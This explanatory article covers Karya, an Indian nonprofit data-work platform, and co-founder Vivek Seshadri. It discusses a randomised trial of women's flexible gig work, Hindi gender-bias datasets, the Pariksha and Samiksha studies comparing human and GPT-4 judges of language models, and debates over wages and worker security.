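MIT Solve's *Karya*, the organisation's entry in a competition for social enterprises, describes the same 25.8% as a rise in household income, but the figure probably refers to workers' own income. The entry gives workers' average income before Karya as $156 a year, and 25.8% of that is about $40. Households in the trial by Ho and colleagues had an average income of about $142 a month. A 25.8% rise for them would be about $440 a year, which is hard to reconcile with Karya's wage totals.

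Even then, the percentage is hard to interpret. Karya says that 72% of workers had no income of their own before joining, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The average therefore depends on whether Karya left these workers out or added up everyone's income before calculating the increase. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what workers would have earned without Karya, or whether they gave up other paid work to do its tasks.

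### A randomised trial in West Bengal

Ho, Jalota and Karandikar provide the best independent evidence about Karya's effects on workers, though they set out to study whether flexible digital work could bring women into paid employment. They recruited 1,670 households in and around Kolkata, each with a woman who could read Hindi or Bengali, had access to an Android phone and was not looking for work. Most of the women had never had a paid job.

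The researchers offered 1,250 of the women a month of speech tasks on Karya's app and used the other 420 as a comparison group. A woman who completed every task could earn 4,000 rupees, about a third of the average participating household's monthly income. The researchers randomly varied whether the women worked at home or in a nearby office, whether they could choose their hours, and whether they could look after children while working.

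Only 15% of the women offered office work started the job. Offering work from home, at fixed hours and without children present, raised the share to 29%. Letting women look after children while they worked raised it to 46%, and also letting them choose their hours made little further difference, at 48%.

Women who worked at home were 20% slower and 4% less accurate than those in an office, probably because interruptions broke up their work. Karya pays by the task, so working more slowly meant earning less per hour. To make this comparison, the researchers waited until the women had answered the first offer, then switched a random half of those with less flexible jobs to the most flexible one. This let them compare home and office workers who had all agreed to work in an office.

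Two to three months later, the researchers offered everyone a second job, which for some was sewing masks or making jewellery. Women whose first offer had been more flexible than the second were about 5 percentage points more likely to start the second job. *Improving Female Labor Force Participation through Flexible, Internet-mediated Gig Work in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, also reports small shifts towards less traditional views of women's work. Attitudes also shifted among children over 12.

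Karya's website presents this result as a threefold increase in women's "take-up of formal jobs". That is misleading, because the women took up month-long, piece-rate gig work on Karya's own app. The trial supports the narrower claim that many women who would turn down an office job will do Karya's tasks at home. It did not test whether Karya raises annual income by a quarter, or whether the gains last. Karya lists a second trial, with the Harvard Kennedy School, as "coming soon", but it is about the effect of placing messages about gender equality in the tasks.

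## Seshadri's role, research and stated views since the spin-out

TIME reported that Seshadri left Microsoft in 2021, but later sources show ties to both Microsoft and Karya. In August 2023, the American business news programme Marketplace introduced Seshadri as Karya's chief technology officer in the interview *How one company hopes to alleviate poverty in India with "ethical data"*. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024) and *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) list Seshadri as a co-author affiliated with both Microsoft and Karya. Microsoft's profile page, *Vivek Seshadri*, still gave the title of principal researcher in a copy stored in October 2024.

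Microsoft may not have updated its undated profile of Seshadri, but the papers are harder to explain. He may have kept a research post while running Karya's technology, or may have returned to one. At least one colleague also appears to have ties to both organizations. An undated Karya team page lists Anurag Shukla as head of platform, and Microsoft Research's *Technology and Empowerment* page lists an engineer of the same name.

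In September 2026 the Microsoft page did not list Seshadri. This is weak evidence of a departure, because the page covers only people who also belong to a second Microsoft centre and gives no leaving dates. The founders' letter in the Karya report for 2025 is signed "Safiya, Manu, & Vivek", without job titles, so Seshadri was still acting as a founder in early 2026. Karya's *About Us* page names no staff, and no dated public statement confirms Seshadri's present title or gives the date the Microsoft post ended.

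### The platform at home and abroad

The Karya team page says Seshadri has worked on the platform's design and development since the beginning. It credits Seshadri with the two-tier architecture behind the Karya Box.

Because Microsoft released the code as open source, other groups could use it without hiring Karya. One group used it to build *Aksharantar* (2022), a dataset that pairs words in Indian scripts with their spellings in English letters. They hired 68 people through two data annotation agencies rather than opening the app to the local public, and kept only those who made errors on fewer than 5% of the words in a trial. Each task contained 100 words, at two rupees a word, and more experienced annotators checked the results. The software worked well for an ordinary agency workforce, but the open licence covers only the code, not Karya's wage rules or its preference for poorer workers.

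Karya tries to pass on both through Platform by Karya, its newer service for outside organisations. The service began operating in 2025 with Leyu in Ethiopia and Digital Green in Kenya, followed by pilots in South Africa and Bangladesh. Local teams design the tasks, recruit the workers and handle payments, but they must follow shared rules on consent, wages and complaints. To support this, according to the Karya report, the engineers let the platform connect to other organisations' payment and login systems, translated the Android app, and arranged for data to stay on servers in the region where people produced it.

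By July 2026, Karya's website gave a total of seven countries. The site's wage figures cover only workers in India unless marked otherwise. Karya does not say how much of the recent engineering Seshadri did.

### Looking for gender bias in Hindi

Seshadri's earlier studies with Karya workers examined whether people on low incomes could type and record their languages well, and the 2024 papers examined whether they could also judge text written by AI systems.

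*Akal Badi ya Bias* takes its title from a Hindi proverb that asks whether wisdom is greater than a buffalo, with "bias" in place of "bhains", the buffalo. Hada and colleagues wanted a collection of gender-biased Hindi sentences, which developers could use to test language technology. They first tried methods that had worked for English or Chinese, and checked samples of the results by hand:

| Source of the sentences | Number checked | Share biased |
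|---|---|---|
| Hindi web text closest in meaning to biased English sentences | 200 | 20% |
| Biased English sentences, machine-translated | 100 | 24% |
| Biased Chinese sentences, machine-translated | 100 | 33% |
| YouTube comments flagged by a classifier trained on Chinese | 100 | 36% |
| YouTube comments scored highest by a model trained on English | 100 | 21% |
| Hindi tweets and news text containing adjectives associated with women | 400 | 1.5% |

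The methods failed for different reasons. News sites had edited out much of the crude language, most of the YouTube comments were in English, and translation made everyday speech stiff and formal. The paper reports a 92% yield for a seventh method, asking GPT-3.5 to write biased sentences. That figure isn't comparable, because the researchers checked only whether those sentences made sense in India, not whether they were biased. The sentences were also repetitive and had little Indian content.

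The team then held a workshop in Lucknow, where 14 Hindi-speaking women aged 18 to 24 acted out scenes, discussed their own experiences and invented stories about two frogs. They called the female frog "afraid" and "weak", and the male one "brave" but sometimes "stupid". The women produced more than 80 examples of biased language. They struggled to agree on a definition of gender bias, partly because they were tired by then and partly because Hindi has no exact equivalent of "bias". The usual words are closer to "discrimination" or "favouritism". Most of the women were university students who had attended gender programmes before, so they were not typical of rural Hindi speakers.

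The second study, in Kannauj district, recruited 15 women from low-income backgrounds through Karya's app. Each woman picked the most and least biased sentence in each of 261 sets of four. An earlier study had used this method successfully with city dwellers. In Kannauj, agreement between the women was 0.08, about what random answers would produce, and rose only to 0.11 after the researchers discarded answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of cases, a woman chose the same sentence as both the most and the least biased.

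Interviews afterwards suggested that the task was the main problem. Training had consisted of a two-hour video call, which many of the women could not follow. The sentences were translations of text by GPT-3.5, and about 30% of them did not suit rural India. Some mentioned cowboys, dating or Thanksgiving, and others, such as "the country discovered new land", had no clear meaning. Because so many participants misunderstood the question, the study can't show how much people's views of bias differ.

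Karya later collected judgements on a far larger scale. Its Sanmati project, funded by the Gates Foundation, worked with 20,000 women on a collection of over 15,000 sentences, which led to ALIGN, a test of gender bias in six languages. The description of ALIGN on Karya's website doesn't include how often the women agreed, which would show whether the problems in Kannauj had been solved.

### Pariksha: people and GPT-4 as judges

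Pariksha, which means "examination", tested 30 language models in ten Indian languages. It was the first time Karya's workers had evaluated AI systems. Sitaram, one of Seshadri's co-authors at Microsoft, called this a "new business opportunity" for Karya in the 2025 talk *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*.

Native speakers wrote 20 questions in each language, of which five were about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One Telugu question asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child. Karya's workers then did two kinds of task on their phones:

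1. They compared two models' answers to the same question, without seeing the models' names, and chose the better one or a tie. They also recorded a spoken reason.
2. They scored single answers for language (0 to 2), quality (0 to 2) and freedom from invented facts (0 or 1).

The researchers turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by whom they beat. They also gave GPT-4 the same tasks to see whether an AI judge could replace people.

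The study covered 21,690 comparisons and 8,640 scores. Three people judged each item, making 90,990 human judgements. Watts and colleagues believed this was the largest human evaluation of language models across several languages, but it used only 200 questions. Every model was compared with every other model on every question, so the 20 models tested in Hindi required 190 comparisons per question, before repeats. The large total makes the rankings on those questions more reliable, but it is little evidence of how the models would do on other questions.

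Watts and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance:

| Task and questions | People with each other | People with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer: all | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Cultural questions | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Other questions | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring one answer: all | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Cultural questions | 0.47 | 0.24 |
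| Other questions | 0.49 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 chose between two answers almost as a person would on health and finance questions. It did much worse at scoring single answers, especially on questions about culture. The results may make GPT-4 look slightly better than it is, because the researchers compared it with the workers' combined judgment, which is more consistent than one person's opinion.

GPT-4 was also too lenient. When people judged that both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than people did. Both GPT-4 and people tended to prefer longer answers, people slightly more so.

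GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B ranked highest, but both are now long out of date. The more lasting result is that an AI judge can rank models much as people do while misjudging many individual answers. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 rankings was 0.76 for comparisons and 0.65 for scores. A developer choosing between models might accept that level of agreement, but an AI judge would be a poor way to decide whether a particular answer is safe to give someone.

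### Samiksha and the work for Anthropic

Samiksha, a later project by Karya, Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project, extended Pariksha's approach by asking ordinary users to write the questions as well. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues presented its first paper, *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), at the CHI conference in 2026. Seshadri is not an author of the paper, so it is evidence about Karya's work rather than his own research.

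The researchers first interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen Karya workers then wrote 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Many of these mixed medicine with family pressure or local belief. In one, a woman's relatives wanted her to breastfeed immediately after birth, while the hospital told her to wait. The researchers' sample questions influenced what the workers wrote, and one about snakebite prompted several about rat bites.

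Twenty-three workers and two AI judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, scored three models' answers. The AI judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores, where 1 is a perfect match. The workers preferred the answers from the Chinese model Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred those from Sarvam-M.

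These numbers don't prove that the people were right. Hamna and colleagues asked workers whether an answer *seemed* accurate, and workers said this was the hardest part to judge. No doctor supplied correct answers for comparison. The analysis also leaves out how well the workers agreed with each other, so inconsistent human scores may account for some of the gap. The workers who wrote the questions all used chatbots regularly, and 14 of the 15 had studied beyond high school, so they may have judged differently from the villagers in Seshadri's early studies.

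Karya has since expanded Samiksha to more than 20,000 questions in 11 languages. It also has workers and subject experts assess the quality of answers in seven Indian languages from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as part of its work for Anthropic. Karya's website includes no results from this work and does not link Seshadri to it.

### What Seshadri means by "ethical data"

In the August 2023 interview, Seshadri told Marketplace that ethical data, to Karya, means "do not exploit" and "empower". Seshadri argued that gig work easily becomes exploitative because it needs little skill, so companies can compete by cutting pay. Karya's nonprofit structure was meant to remove its incentive to do the same. Seshadri also said the work must not harm people mentally or physically.

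Empowerment was the more ambitious goal. Seshadri pointed out that governments were passing laws to protect private data, but no similar framework existed for people who produce data to train AI. Seshadri wanted the value of AI services to be "proportionately shared" with those people, and described Karya's efforts as incremental steps towards this.

Seshadri did not want data work to become a career, because Karya's purpose was to create routes out of poverty: "It is gig work, and we want to keep it that way." Workers would reach a certain level of earnings and then move on to two programmes in development, Karya Learn and Karya Grow. Asked whether the model could grow, Seshadri said "we will definitely find out with us" but expected that it could. Seshadri also said that if Karya ever had to abandon its principles to survive, "that's the day I would call the Karya experiment a failure".

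Seshadri's public comments have been about who benefits from AI and do not appear to address wider risks such as losing control of advanced systems. The letter in Karya's 2025 report is a joint statement, and Chopra has given most of the replies to critics.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI companies still get their data cheaply and keep most of the value. TIME reported that Karya sells data at the market rate, so clients pay about what they would pay elsewhere, and the workers' extra income comes from the margin that an ordinary data company would have kept. Karya's resale payments do not change this much, because they give workers a share of the data's price but not of the earnings from services built with it. A company could buy a dataset once, build a profitable product and owe the workers nothing more. Seshadri responded in the interview that the whole industry would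 have to recognise the gap between what data are worth and what workers earn, which describes the problem fairly but leaves the solution to Karya's customers.

In Pariksha, Watts and colleagues report that workers received 10 rupees per item and took about five minutes over each, which comes to 120 rupees, or roughly $1.45, an hour. At that rate, wages for all 90,990 judgements would have come to only about $11,000. The hourly rate fits the paper's statement that Karya pays "several times the minimum wage", but it is less than a third of the $5 an hour that Seshadri had quoted to Marketplace for recording sentences. Evaluation is also harder than recording, and some workers had to search the web to check facts. The five-minute figure is approximate, but workers would have needed to finish an item in about 90 seconds to earn $5 an hour.

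The work is also insecure. When TIME visited Karnataka in 2023, a 21-year-old student named Kanakaraj could earn more in an hour with Karya than in a day of farm labour, which paid 350 rupees. But the project offered only about six hours of work. Chopra replied that transcription tasks would soon bring "significantly more". Seshadri asked a room of workers whether they could take on the new task of finding mistakes in Kannada sentences, and all of them said yes.

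Their enthusiasm does not answer the objection, because Seshadri's case for short-term work depends on that work leading to further opportunities. According to the Karya report, Karya Learn began in February 2025, a year and a half after the interview. Neither the report nor Karya's 2026 website mentions Karya Grow. The report calls Karya "helpful for most of our workers and consequential for some of them".

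Sceptics worry most about the precedent of Sama, an outsourcing company that also began as a nonprofit aiming to reduce poverty through data work and later became a business. An earlier TIME investigation found that some of its workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour working on data for ChatGPT, and many said the material had traumatised them. A worker on a Facebook project said Sama had fired him for campaigning for better conditions. In 2018 Sama's founder defended low pay to the BBC, arguing that higher wages could disrupt local economies.

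Chopra responded to the investigation in tweets, saying that Karya could pay 20 times the minimum wage and remain sustainable. By mid-2023, Karya had also turned down four offers of content moderation work that would have exposed workers to traumatic material. The research supports this part of the reply. In Pariksha, Watts and colleagues used only automated checks to find toxic answers, because they thought it unethical to show such answers to Karya's workers. The Hindi study did involve offensive sentences, but the researchers limited how many each woman saw and told the women to skip any that made them uncomfortable.

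In 2025 Karya and the Aapti Institute wrote a code of conduct covering pay, consent, complaints and transparency. Karya says it uses the code internally for "reflection and improvement", which is a weaker safeguard than enforcement by an outside body. The founders' other safeguard, the ban on taking profits, does not remove the pressure to win contracts or replace lost grants. Subhashree Dutta of The/Nudge Institute, which gave Karya an early grant, told TIME that Karya could stay true to its values and still attract money, but she did not think it had yet been seriously tested on the choice between nonprofit and for-profit work.
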